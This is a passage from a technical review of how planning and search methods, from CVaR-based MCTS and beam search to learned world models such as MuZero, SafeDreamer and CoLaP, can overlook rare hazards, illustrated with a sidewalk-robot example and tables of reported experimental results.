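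W is the largest single-step ratio p/q raised to the power of the number of steps. Drawing dangerous outcomes more often means drawing ordinary ones less often, so the largest ratio exceeds 1 whenever q differs from p. If it is 1.1, W is about 2.6 over ten steps and nearly 14,000 over a hundred. The bound is therefore tightest without importance sampling. DESPOT's guarantee still holds in a weaker form when importance sampling is added, but the evidence that this improves planning comes from the experiments.

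### Planning for the worst few percent

Importance sampling helps a planner estimate an average, but the average is still what the planner tries to improve. Another approach is to change the goal. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average result over the worst given fraction of cases. Suppose that 19 out of 20 fast trips take 10 minutes and the other takes 110 because of a slide, while slow trips always take 16:

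| Measure | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 15 | 16 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 60 | 16 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 110 | 16 |

A robot that minimizes average time goes fast, and one that minimizes either CVaR goes slowly. The extra caution is limited, because averaging over the worst 5% of trips effectively multiplies the probability of any event rarer than 5% by 20. If the slide happened in only 1% of trips, the worst 5% would include four ordinary trips for every slide, and the CVaR would be 30 minutes.

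In a plan with many steps, designers have to decide where to apply CVaR. *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) compares three options. The most natural is to apply it to the total cost of a run, but the planner then has to track the whole distribution of possible totals, which usually takes too much computation. Applying it afresh at every step, to the situations that might come next, takes less. Pariente and Indelman developed planners of this kind earlier that year in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, and reported lower tail risk than with ordinary planners. However, when the planner uses the worst 5% of outcomes, the error bound for this method can grow by a factor of 20 at each step, or 3.2 million over five steps.

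Their newer method applies CVaR only to the agent's uncertainty about its current state, so the error from sampling future situations no longer depends on how cautious the planner is. But the planner still averages over future accidents, so a sidewalk robot that knows exactly where it is would behave as before.

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, keep average reward as the goal and use CVaR as a limit on cost. Their CVaR-MCTS scores each action like this:

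score = average reward + exploration bonus − λ × (CVaR of cost + margin − remaining budget)

The margin is larger for actions that the search has rarely tried. The multiplier λ, which sets how heavily the search weighs risk, rises when the estimated CVaR is over budget and falls when it is under. A second version, Wasserstein-MCTS, adds a further margin because a CVaR estimated from a few samples may be too low. It plans for the worst distribution within a certain distance of the sampled one, and that distance shrinks as the search visits the state more often.

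Zhang and colleagues prove that if the estimated CVaR is within the limit and the search has visited each state in the tree often enough, the true CVaR stays close to the limit with high probability. For one type of cost, with an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their formula requires about 150,000 visits to each state when CVaR covers the worst 10% of cases, and about 15 million when it covers the worst 1%.

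They tested seven methods on four simulated driving tasks, with rewards and costs scaled from 0 to 1. These are the highway results for three of them:

| Method | Average reward | CVaR of cost, worst 10% | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MCTS | 0.41 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| CVaR-MCTS | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Wasserstein-MCTS | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The other three tasks gave similar results. The safer planners also earned more reward, but a planner that only has to maximize average reward should earn at least as much as one that must also respect a safety limit, if both search well. Ordinary MCTS was probably searching badly in these tests, so they don't show how much reward a planner must give up to be safer when the two goals conflict.

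Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, chose five benchmarks in which the action with the best average is not the safest. Ordinary MCTS stores one average for each action. Their two planners store a whole distribution of returns, as a fixed grid of values in CATSO and as a set of adjustable points in PATSO. Each planner draws a plausible distribution for every action, computes its CVaR, adds an exploration bonus and tries the action with the highest total. The table gives the share of 200 test runs that ended in each benchmark's catastrophe, averaged over 50 repetitions:

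| Benchmark and catastrophe | Ordinary MCTS | CATSO | PATSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure hunt, failure | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Road network, largest cost on a risky road | 1.4% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Shortcut beside a cliff, fall | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Betting game, bankruptcy | 11% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| Guarded maze, severe penalty | 31% | 0.7% | 0% |

The reductions were large except in the road network, where CATSO was no safer than ordinary MCTS. PATSO still went bankrupt in about one in 24 betting games.

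Trinh and colleagues report no average returns, but these can be estimated for two of the benchmarks from the payoffs. In the treasure hunt, the risky branch yields 500 with probability 0.4 and otherwise loses 10, for an average of 194, while the safe branch yields 2. The cautious planners therefore gave up about 192 on average to avoid a loss of 10, because CVaR averaged only the worst 25% of cases, which exclude the prize. In the road network, a small lane always costs 4 and an ordinary street costs 3.4 on average, so seven segments cost 28 by lane and an average of 23.8 by street. PATSO's average cost in its worst 5% of runs was 28.2, which suggests that it kept almost entirely to lanes, making its trips more predictable but raising their average cost by up to 18%.

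The treasure hunt shows that CVaR can be a poor measure of safety when the worst outcome is only a small loss. Designers who use it have to make sure that the results the agent avoids are bad enough to justify what it gives up to avoid them.

### Disasters that no sample contains

CVaR can't give extra weight to a disaster that is missing from the samples. For the robot in the example where a slide adds 100,000 minutes, the true CVaR over the worst 5% is 2,010 minutes for the fast trip and 415 for the slow one, a much stronger reason to slow down than the averages of 110 and 35. But most sets of 100 simulated fast trips contain no slide. The estimated CVaR of the fast trip is then 10 minutes, and a robot that uses CVaR goes fast, just like one that uses the average.

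Trinh and colleagues' benchmarks don't test this situation. Their planners ran between 10,000 and 100,000 simulations, and ordinary MCTS encountered the catastrophes in 1.4% to 60% of runs. At those rates, the planner samples many catastrophes and only has to give them enough weight.

The extra margin in Wasserstein-MCTS allows for losses outside the sample. However, it depends on how often the search has visited a state, so it is the same for every action available in that state. It may make the planner more cautious in general, but it does not identify which action leads to the unseen disaster.

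Importance sampling helps a planner find rare disasters only if the designer or the learning program has made their causes more common in the simulations. Suppose half of the robot's slides come from ice and half from spilled oil, and the designer makes only ice more common. Nearly every planning run will then estimate that slides add about 50 minutes to a fast trip on average, when the true figure is 100. About one run in 40 will include an oil slide, which will raise its estimate by 2,000 minutes. An engineer who ran the planner ten times would probably see ten similar answers and conclude that the estimate was reliable.

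In two test problems in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021), one importance-sampling method gave nearly the same estimate on every run but heavily underestimated the probability of the rare event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which studies rare failures of language models, calls the cause of such errors under-coverage and notes that it can also produce extremely large weights.

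Choosing q also becomes harder as the world gets more complicated. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) points out that the variance of importance sampling can grow exponentially with the number of variables. For this reason, most tests of self-driving cars that use importance sampling cover only short scenes with a few moving objects. Even in Pocman, Luo and colleagues got no benefit from a q they wrote by hand. It made the ghosts chase the player more often at every distance, and the planner scored 317.02, about the same as DESPOT. With the learned q, which raised the chance of a chase by different amounts at different distances, the planner scored 326.92.

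A learned q can also miss rare disasters, because it is trained on simulated runs in which disasters occur at their natural rate. If a disaster happens in one run in a million, 50,000 training runs have only about a 5% chance of including it. Splitting avoids part of this problem because it needs only a measure of how close a simulated future is to disaster, but someone still has to supply that measure.

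All these methods also assume that the simulator's probabilities are correct. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of MCTS for simulators whose probabilities and rewards may be wrong. Its estimates converge about as fast as those of ordinary MCTS. A planner like this could allow for slides being more common than in the simulator, but its designers would still have to decide how wrong the simulator might be.

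## Experiments with beam search and other selective search

Selective search leaves out futures that scored badly or looked unlikely, whereas the sampling planners above leave them out by chance. The consequences depend on whether the search discarded one of the agent's own options, an opponent's reply or a chance outcome.

If a selective search discards one of the agent's options, the agent may lose the safest plan. The prediction for the plan it keeps can still be right, though, so a check on that plan, such as a limit on the predicted chance of a slide, can still catch a danger. If the search discards a dangerous reply or chance outcome, the prediction omits that danger, so the same check can't catch it.

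### How a beam search drops the safe plan

Suppose the sidewalk robot plans a three-step trip with a beam of width 2, and a slide costs 600 minutes. It can start along the sidewalk (3 minutes), through a parking lot (4) or up to a park path (6). The park path takes 3 minutes for each later step and stays away from traffic. Every other route ends on an icy slope beside the street. Going down the slope fast takes 3 minutes with a 0.1 chance of a slide, and going slowly takes 5 minutes with a 0.02 chance. The search scores each partial plan by its expected minutes so far:

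| Step | Plans scored | Plans kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sidewalk 3, parking lot 4, park path 6 | Sidewalk, parking lot |
| 2 | Sidewalk then sidewalk 6, parking lot then sidewalk 7, sidewalk then arcade 8, parking lot then alley 10 | The plans at 6 and 7 |
| 3 | Slowly down the slope 23 or 24, fast 69 or 70 | The plan at 23 |

The robot ends up with a 23-minute plan with a 2% chance of a slide. The park path would have taken 12 minutes with no chance of a slide, but the search dropped it at the first step because it was 2 minutes slower than the parking lot. The model included the slope and both slide probabilities, and it correctly predicted the 23 minutes.

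A beam of width 3 would keep the park path for one more step and then drop it, because three other plans would score better than its 9 minutes. A beam of width 4 would find it. But as described earlier, Wang and colleagues proved that no fixed width is enough for every problem.

A better score would also solve this case. If each score included the lowest possible cost of the remaining steps, the park path would start at 12, the sidewalk at 23 and the parking lot at 24. But the designer or another program would already have to know about the slope to supply those numbers.

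### Pruning the reasoning of language models

Tree of Thoughts, a method from 2023, applies this kind of search to reasoning. A language model proposes several possible next steps, an evaluator (often the same model) rates them, and the search continues from the best few. *PAC-CF* (2026), which studies this kind of pruning, gives an example from a puzzle in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers, here 4, 7, 8 and 8. An evaluator that preferred numbers near 24 would discard 7 × 8 = 56, a correct first step because 56 − 4 × 8 = 24. It would prefer 8 + 8 = 16, even though no combination of 16, 4 and 7 makes 24. In the paper's example, the search averages several ratings of each step before pruning, which reduces random errors but can't correct a mistake that the evaluator makes every time.

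Two theoretical results reach opposite conclusions about such searches because they make opposite assumptions about the right path. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the fact that a beam that holds b paths can lose the best one only if at least b rivals score as well or better, and proves an upper bound on the expected number of such rivals. The proof assumes that the language model already assigns the best path a higher probability than any rival, by a margin that grows with every step.

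*Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) analyzes problems where the right path is rare and the evaluator prefers a common, easy step. If each proposal has at least a one-in-four chance of being the easy step, the chance that none of 16 proposals is the easy step is at most about 1%. Extra proposals therefore make the wrong choice more likely. A wider beam doesn't help either, because the easy path keeps scoring better at later steps. Beam search is least reliable when the right step is unusual, and a precaution against a rare danger may well be unusual.

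Experiments on mathematics problems suggest that ratings of early steps are often unreliable. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) compared tree searches that rate single steps with a simpler method, which writes several complete solutions and picks the best. The tree searches used more computation and were no more accurate. Step ratings became less reliable the further a step was from the end of a solution, yet a beam search has to use those early ratings first. Among the tree searches, a beam of width 8 was the most accurate, because it kept steps that were rated poorly at first but led to better ones later. *Domain-Specialized Tree of Thought through Plug-and-Play Predictors* (2026), however, found on another reasoning test that very wide beams used a lot of computation and added little accuracy, probably because of the limits of the language model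 itself.

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) widens the search only where several agents disagree. Its system compares their reasoning at those points and can keep more than one branch open, since a single early misjudgment could otherwise permanently remove the correct line of reasoning.

A high survival rate for good branches can be misleading. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe that read a model's internal state chose which branches to continue. On nine tasks outside its training data, the best branch survived 96 of 99 pruning decisions. But in 35 of the experiment's 48 tasks, every branch earned the same reward, so any pruning rule would have kept a best branch. In a more informative test on 180 harder questions, the probe scored 0.456, against 0.439 for random pruning, a real but small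 advantage.

These experiments measured correct answers, not safety. None counted how often pruning discarded a safer plan in a task where the agent could do damage. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem harms nobody, but *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that many search methods rely on undoing actions, and an agent can't undo sending an email, making a trade or giving a patient medicine.

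The closest safety study, *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026), tests an agent by searching the action sequences it is reasonably likely to produce and estimating the probability that it stays safe. The search found unsafe sequences that ordinary tests, with one or a few runs, had missed. This method measures what an agent might do, but it doesn't show which safer plans the agent's own search discarded.

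### Traps in chess

A chess program that overlooks an opponent's reply can give the opponent a forced win. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) studied "search traps", positions where the opponent can force a win soon after the player's mistake. In a level-5 trap, the win takes at most five further moves, counting both players' moves.

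Shallow traps are common in chess. Ramanujan and colleagues examined 200 grandmaster games and 200 games in which a program played about a third of its moves at random. After 47 moves, counting both sides, about 12% of positions in the grandmaster games and as many as 15% in the other games contained a move into a shallow trap.

The researchers then compared two search methods. Minimax examines every move and every reply to a fixed depth, and assumes that both sides choose their best moves, so it always finds a trap within that depth. UCT is MCTS with the UCB1 rule described earlier. Both methods examined the same number of positions. A value of 1 means a certain win and −1 a certain loss, so a perfect search would give every trap move a value of −1. UCT produced these values on one board for each trap level:

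| Trap level | UCT's favorite move | Move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | 0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

UCT never rated a trap move highest, but at levels 5 and 7 the gap between the trap move and the top-rated move was 0.01 or less. The gap was small partly because UCT averages over the opponent's replies. Suppose the opponent has 30 replies, one of which wins while the other 29 lead to even positions. If the search tries them equally often, the average value is about −0.03. A good opponent will choose the winning reply, so the true value is −1. UCT would eventually shift its simulations toward that reply, but in a deeper trap the reply scores well only after the search has found the right moves to follow it.

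More computing time often didn't help UCT recognize traps. Ramanujan and colleagues started it inside the traps and let it examine up to ten times as many positions as minimax needed. UCT recognized the level-3 trap, but at levels 5 and 7 its estimates generally stayed above −0.15, although it found the level-7 trap in some runs. In the level-5 trap, it devoted nearly 70% of its effort to positions deeper than the forced win.

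These results apply to UCT without a trained neural network. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at chess using MCTS guided by such a network, so good guidance can make up for much of this weakness.

### AlphaGo's fourth game

Ramanujan and colleagues expected shallow traps to be rare or absent in Go, where the result depends on territory across the whole board. Even so, in March 2016 an unusual reply helped Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, win a game against DeepMind's AlphaGo, the strongest Go program of its time. AlphaGo won the other four games of the match and was leading in this one, the fourth, until Lee played move 78.

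AlphaGo's policy network had learned from human experts which moves people tend to prefer, and it guided the search toward them. A second network estimated the chance of winning from each position. A member of the AlphaGo team told the University of Toronto that the search could override the policy network if it found better moves. Google put the chance of a player choosing move 78 at 1 in 10,000. It gave the same figure for AlphaGo's own move 37 in the second game, so a low rating didn't always keep a move out of the search.

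On its next move, AlphaGo still estimated its chance of winning at 70%. The estimate dropped sharply at move 87, and AlphaGo then made a series of bad moves. The Go commentator David Ormerod suggested that the search had pruned an important line of play, but no detailed analysis of the game was available at the time.

In *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, Garlock (2016) reports that Redmond, a professional player, reviewed the game and became convinced that Lee's move 78 didn't work. If so, AlphaGo had a good answer and failed to play it. Aja Huang of DeepMind later explained that the policy network had not guided the search to the right continuation after Lee's move. On this account, the search neglected one of AlphaGo's own good options as well as Lee's move. The game is a good example of a selective search failing in an unfamiliar position, but weak evidence that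 pruning move 78 beforehand caused the loss.

Move 78 also shows how rare replies differ from rare accidents. An opponent looks for the replies that do the most damage, whereas a sidewalk doesn't become icier because a slide would do more harm. A move that people almost never play can become likely when it offers the only chance of winning, so a reply's rarity in past games is a poor reason to ignore it.

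### Selecting lucky futures

A search can also hide bad luck by choosing outcomes along with actions, the mistake that all-outcomes determinization makes. Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, built a planner that can make it too. Their Trajectory Transformer treats a recorded run as one long sequence of states, actions and rewards, and learns to predict each item from the earlier ones, much as a language model predicts the next word. It plans with a modified beam search:

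1. Extend each partial sequence with likely actions, results and rewards.
2. Add the predicted rewards so far to an estimate of later rewards.
3. Keep the sequences with the highest totals and repeat.
4. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, then plan again from the new state.

This design has a safety advantage. The search draws its actions from the same model that predicts their results, so it tends to avoid unusual actions, whose results the model is likely to get wrong. But when it keeps the sequences with the highest totals, it favors lucky outcomes as well as good actions.

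Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, give a minimal example with two actions, each of which has two equally likely results:

| Action | Possible returns | Average | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 or −10 | 0 | 10 | −10 |
| B | 6 or 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Action B is better on average and in the worst case, but the beam search picks A because the sequence "A, then 10" has the highest return. This choice is wrong even if the model predicts all four results with the right probabilities.

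More searching can strengthen this bias when a planner picks the best sequence it samples, because each extra sample is another chance to find a lucky result. If an action has a 10% chance of a lucky result, five samples include at least one about 41% of the time, and 50 samples do 99.5% of the time. If the planner averaged its samples instead, taking more of them would make it more accurate.

Villaflor and colleagues tested this in a simple driving simulation. A car follows another that either speeds up or brakes hard at the last moment, each half the time, and the following car can't tell in advance which it will be. The following car earns reward for distance and loses 100 for a crash. With its default settings, the Trajectory Transformer never crashed but drove too cautiously, with an average return of 58.8. When the researchers let the search consider less likely sequences, it crashed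 in about 8% of trials because it sometimes picked a sequence in which both cars kept going at top speed. Its average return rose to 67.3, so a designer who tuned the search by average return would have chosen the setting that led to crashes.

Decision Transformer selects for lucky outcomes even though it doesn't use beam search. It learns which action usually preceded a given return, and the user then specifies a high return. With the highest return in the driving data as the target, its car crashed every time the car ahead braked.

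*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) explains why more data doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the sidewalk robot's recorded trips take 10 minutes when it goes fast without sliding, 610 when it goes fast and slides, and at least 15 when it goes slowly. If the robot chooses its action by looking up what it did on 10-minute trips, it will always go fast, because it went fast on all of them. None of those trips contains a slide, so selecting trips by their result removes the slides from the data however many trips are recorded.

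Paster and colleagues prove that, even with unlimited data, an agent trained this way can reliably achieve a target only if the target carries no information about how chance events turned out. A 10-minute trip fails this condition because it implies that no slide occurred. In their experiments with the puzzle game 2048, increasing the training data from 250,000 to 5 million recorded steps did not improve the agent given high returns as its target.

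### Separating choices from luck

Both groups of researchers fix the problem by separating what the agent controls from what it doesn't. Villaflor and colleagues train one model of the agent's possible behaviors and another of how the world might respond. Their planner, SPLT, considers up to 16 behaviors and 16 futures, predicts the return for every combination, and chooses the behavior whose worst result is best:

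choice = maximum over behaviors of (minimum over futures of return)

In the two-action example, this rule picks B. In the simple driving test, SPLT never crashed and averaged a return of 78.5, almost equal to the 78.6 of the best controller used to collect the data.

The results were less clear in CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator. The first test used routes in a town that was absent from the training data, and the second involved more complex traffic:

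| Method | Successful trips, new town | Collisions per km, complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded driving | 95.3% | 4.6 |
| Trajectory Transformer | 89.0% | 3.2 |
| Decision Transformer, highest return | 92.0% | 1.7 |
| SPLT | 96.3% | 1.9 |
| IQL (cautious learning, no planning) | 99.0% | 2.1 |

SPLT did better than the Trajectory Transformer in both tests, as one would expect if selecting lucky futures causes crashes. But Decision Transformer, which often crashed in the simple test, had slightly fewer collisions than SPLT in complex traffic, though its results varied widely between training runs. The methods also use different models, so the tests don't isolate the effect of the search. Villaflor and colleagues only suspect that optimism caused the Trajectory Transformer's failures in the new town.

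SPLT's rule ignores probabilities, so a very unlikely bad future counts as much as a likely one. Like CVaR, it can't protect the agent against a hazard that is missing from all the predicted futures.

ESPER, the method of Paster and colleagues, uses averages instead of worst cases. It learns to group recorded runs by what the agent did, so that the groups contain as little information as possible about chance events. It then assigns each run its group's average return. For the sidewalk robot, fast trips with and without slides would belong to the same group. With a 600-minute penalty for a slide, fast trips average 70 minutes and slow trips 27, so a robot aiming for the shortest average time goes slowly.

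Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on a gambling task, 2048 and Connect Four. In Connect Four, some of the recorded games came from a player who always used the rightmost column, a strategy that works when the opponent happens to leave that column open. The table gives the best average return each method achieved, where 1 is the maximum:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL (cautious value learning) | ESPER |
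|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives two figures for Decision Transformer at Connect Four, 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in the results table. ESPER did better than both. CQL also solved the gambling task, so an agent can avoid this mistake without ESPER if it learns the average value of its actions.

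ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of how the world responds. Its averages, like a sampling planner's, leave out any hazard missing from the recorded runs.

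## Experiments with learned world models

In most of the experiments so far, the simulator included the hazard, and the planner either deleted it or never examined it. A learned model can lose a hazard earlier, during training, even when the recordings contain many examples of it.

### How training averages the outcomes

Suppose engineers train a network to predict how far sideways the sidewalk robot moves during a fast step. Nine times out of ten it doesn't move sideways at all, and otherwise it slides 2 meters into the street. Training usually adjusts a network until the average squared difference between its predictions and the recordings is as small as possible. If the network can give only one prediction per action, the candidates compare like this:

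| Predicted sideways movement | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 m (no slide) | 0.40 |
| 0.2 m | 0.36 |
| 2 m (slide) | 3.60 |

The best prediction is 0.2 meters, the average of the two outcomes and a value that never occurs. If the curb is half a meter away, the predicted position is still on the sidewalk, so a planner with a 600-minute penalty for entering the street adds no penalty. The true average penalty is 60 minutes. The error comes from averaging the positions before calculating the penalty. Calculating the penalty for each outcome and then averaging would give the correct expected penalty.

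With a slide probability of 0.001, the best single prediction moves by only 2 millimeters, so an engineer looking at the output would see a robot that never slides. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes the general problem in video models, where one history can have several valid futures. A pedestrian may wait, cross after the car has passed, or step in front of it, and averaging these futures produces a prediction that matches none of them.

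Limited capacity also causes blind spots, since a compressed model tends to lose details that rarely affect its predictions. In their survey of safe world models, Wang and colleagues describe experiments in which backgrounds unrelated to the task used up a model's capacity or disrupted the agent. They also warn that a detail can be irrelevant to reward and still matter for safety.

The recordings may also contain no example of the hazard. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026), a study of models written as code, shows that the chance of this follows the same formula as the chance that every sampled future misses an event. More recordings make such a gap less likely but don't prevent averaging. A model that can predict several futures avoids averaging, but it still can't predict a slide if none was recorded.

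### From MuZero to pessimistic ensembles

MuZero, DeepMind's 2019 successor to AlphaZero, learned its own model of each game instead of using the written rules. The model predicts rewards, good moves and the likely final result, but not the board itself. It is deterministic, so each action leads to one next state, which suits chess and Go because nothing random happens in them. In a game with dice, such a model can still learn the average value of a sequence of moves, because it trains on the results of real games, but its search can't plan a different reply to each roll.

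Stochastic MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2022, splits every step in two. The model first predicts the situation after the player's own move, then assigns a probability to each of a set of learned chance outcomes, and the search branches on those outcomes. It did better than the original MuZero at backgammon and the puzzle game 2048, and played Go about as well. Chance events are common in backgammon and 2048 and well represented in the training data. The least likely rolls in backgammon each come up about once in 36 throws, so training includes every roll many thousands of times.

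Other researchers worked on model exploitation, the selection effect by which planners find the plans that a model overrates. PETS (2018) trains several networks on the same data and plans with all of them. Each network predicts a range of outcomes, which covers randomness in the world, while disagreement between the networks indicates that the data were too thin to settle the matter. MOPO (2020) then charges the agent for uncertainty:

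adjusted reward = predicted reward − λ × model uncertainty

MOReL, from the same year, uses a blunter rule. When its networks' predictions for an action differ by more than a set amount, it treats the action as leading to an artificial dead end with a large penalty.

This pessimism protects the agent only if the networks disagree where they are wrong. Suppose five networks have learned from runs on dry pavement. A puddle looks unfamiliar, so their predictions may scatter and the penalty may keep the robot away from it. Black ice looks like dry pavement, so all five will probably agree that the robot keeps its footing. Wang and colleagues note that the paper on COMBO, a later method, reported settings in which unreliable uncertainty estimates hurt performance. They also point out that the research on these estimates doesn't establish that they are accurate for rare hazards or for the particular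 plans a planner chooses.

### Adding a separate safety cost

A penalty for uncertainty treats all errors alike, whether they concern a late parcel or an injured pedestrian. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, instead trained a world model to predict a safety cost alongside the reward. One version of their agent plans like this:

1. Simulate many action sequences in the learned model and estimate the total reward and total cost of each.
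2. If enough sequences stay under the cost limit, keep the safe ones with the highest reward. Otherwise, keep those with the lowest cost.
3. Generate new sequences that resemble the ones kept, and repeat.
4. Carry out the first action of the resulting plan, then plan again.

Huang and colleagues report that SafeDreamer achieves nearly zero cost on various tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulations in which robots pursue goals among hazards. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) later compared SafeDreamer with other methods and confirmed the low cost, but found that SafeDreamer sacrificed a lot of reward to achieve it. SafeDreamer stopped improving on two tasks with four-legged robots that methods without a world model learned to do. A robot that hardly moves hits few hazards, so a low cost is better evidence of safety when the reward is also high.

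A strict cost limit doesn't guarantee safe behavior either. In the same comparison, one method without a world model had the worst safety record of all when its limit was 2 per run, and did much better when the limit was 25.

Several newer projects build on the idea of a separate cost. Wang and colleagues describe two of them, PIGDreamer (2025) and ActSafe (2025). PIGDreamer gives the agent extra information during training to help it represent hazards that it will later see only partly. ActSafe explores new actions while keeping to a pessimistic set of policies believed to be safe. SafeDojo (2026) uses a video world model for all of its training of robots that follow spoken or written instructions, so mistakes during practice cause no physical damage.

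All of these methods calculate the safety cost from predicted futures. Like CVaR, a safety cost therefore helps only against hazards that the predictions include, not those that averaging has removed.

### Planning a route around thin ice

*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) addresses averaging directly. It starts with LeWorldModel, which compresses each camera image into 192 numbers and predicts the numbers for the next image. LeWorldModel's planner compares sequences of actions and picks the one whose predicted final image is closest to an image of the goal.

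The main example is an agent that can cross a patch of ice or walk around it. The direct path takes 10 steps (a step is five short actions). Halfway across, the agent has a 50% chance of falling through and staying stuck until the run ends at step 50. The detour always takes 20 steps.

direct path: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 steps on average

LeWorldModel's planner chooses the route across the ice, even though the detour around the edge is better. It predicts only one future, somewhere between crossing safely and falling through, in which the agent doesn't fall. Even if the prediction included a fall, the planner scores outcomes by closeness to the goal, so it would rate an agent stuck in the ice near the goal above one still walking around the edge.

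Chowdhury and colleagues prove that better search can't make up for the averaging. They construct two worlds with the same average prediction, one where the crossing is safe and one where it can trap the agent for good. A planner that has only the average must behave the same way in both. Its losses in the two worlds, compared with the best policy in each, add up to at least

p × (L − T) / 2 steps, rounded down

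where p is the chance of falling, L is the length of the run and T is the length of the crossing. With the numbers from the ice example, that is 10 steps.

Their own planner, CoLaP (for Contingent Latent Planning), leaves the world model alone and changes how the agent uses it in three ways.

CoLaP simulates eight possible futures for each plan and averages their scores. A small extra network turns each of the world model's predictions into a random sample of what might come next. This network learns from the world model's errors on 5,000 recorded runs that were not in the world model's training data. Errors on the training runs would be misleadingly small, because a model can partly memorize them.

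**A score that counts time.** CoLaP replaces closeness to the goal with a learned estimate of the number of steps still needed to get there. The network that makes this estimate looks at pairs of recorded images. It pushes the estimated time between random images as high as it can, while keeping consecutive images about one step apart or less. The estimate must be able to differ by direction. Falling takes one step, and if climbing out counted as equally quick, a fall could never add more than one step to the estimated trip. Since no recording shows an agent climbing out, nothing holds down the estimate in that direction, and the network learns that falls are permanent without anyone labeling them as failures. (By the same logic, it could mistake a reversible change for a permanent one if nobody had recorded the reversal.)

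Each plan in CoLaP includes an alternative continuation. After one or two steps, CoLaP sorts the eight futures into two groups by what the agent would see, and each group gets the continuation that suits it better. Futures that look alike must continue alike, which avoids hindsight optimization's error of planning separately for each future. This feature is meant for cases where it helps to look before acting. Suppose two doors each lead to the goal in 10 steps, but one is locked, and trying the wrong one adds 8 steps. Guessing takes 14 steps on average. Checking a switch that shows which door is locked adds 2 steps, bringing the total to 12.

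### What the ice experiments found

Chowdhury and colleagues tested CoLaP on nine simulated tasks, with 200 runs of each method per task. Seven tasks contain an irreversible accident. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal. The second column uses CoLaP's time score with a single predicted future, and the last shows the best of three policies that learn directly from recordings and don't plan:

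| Task | Original planner | One future, time score | CoLaP | Best without planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ice patch | 75.0% | 77.5% | 99.5% | 67.0% |
| Cracked floor at one of two doors | 39.0% | 57.5% | 83.5% | 73.5% |
| Arm, thin danger zone | 60.5% | 67.5% | 92.0% | 78.0% |
| Arm, wide danger zone | 57.0% | 69.0% | 90.5% | 79.5% |
| Locked door | 0% | 60.5% | 71.0% | 7.0% |
| Random pushes, no accidents | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
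| Block can fall into a pit | 37.5% | 14.5% | 13.5% | 42.0% |
| Pusher can fall into a pit | 46.0% | 36.0% | 50.5% | 65.5% |
| Cube can fall into a hole | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 32.5% |

On the ice task, every planner that simulated several futures reached the goal in at least 96.5% of runs, compared with 77.5% for the planner that simulated only one. When the researchers checked predictions made just before a real fall, the single prediction looked like an agent that had not fallen. In one such case, two of CoLaP's eight samples showed the fall, close to the real fall rate of 29% on that stretch of ice.

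Simulating eight futures takes longer than simulating one, so the gain might have come from the extra computation. To test this, the researchers let the planner with one future consider 20 to 22 times as many plans, which made the planning times equal. That planner improved by 10 points on the ice task and by no more than 1.5 points on the other three, but CoLaP still scored higher on all four.

Seeing the accident turned out to be of little use without a score that counted it properly. The next table gives average success on the ice, cracked-floor and two arm tasks, without the alternative continuations:

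| Score | One future | Eight futures |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Estimated time to the goal | 67.9% | 88.9% |

Sampling futures added 6.5 points on average with the old score and 21 with the new one. With the old score, it also made the agent worse on the arm task with the wide danger zone. A version of the time score that treated both directions alike reached only 61.1% with eight futures, no better than measuring closeness. Adding sampled futures to an existing planner may therefore improve safety very little if the planner's score gives a stuck agent credit for being near its goal.

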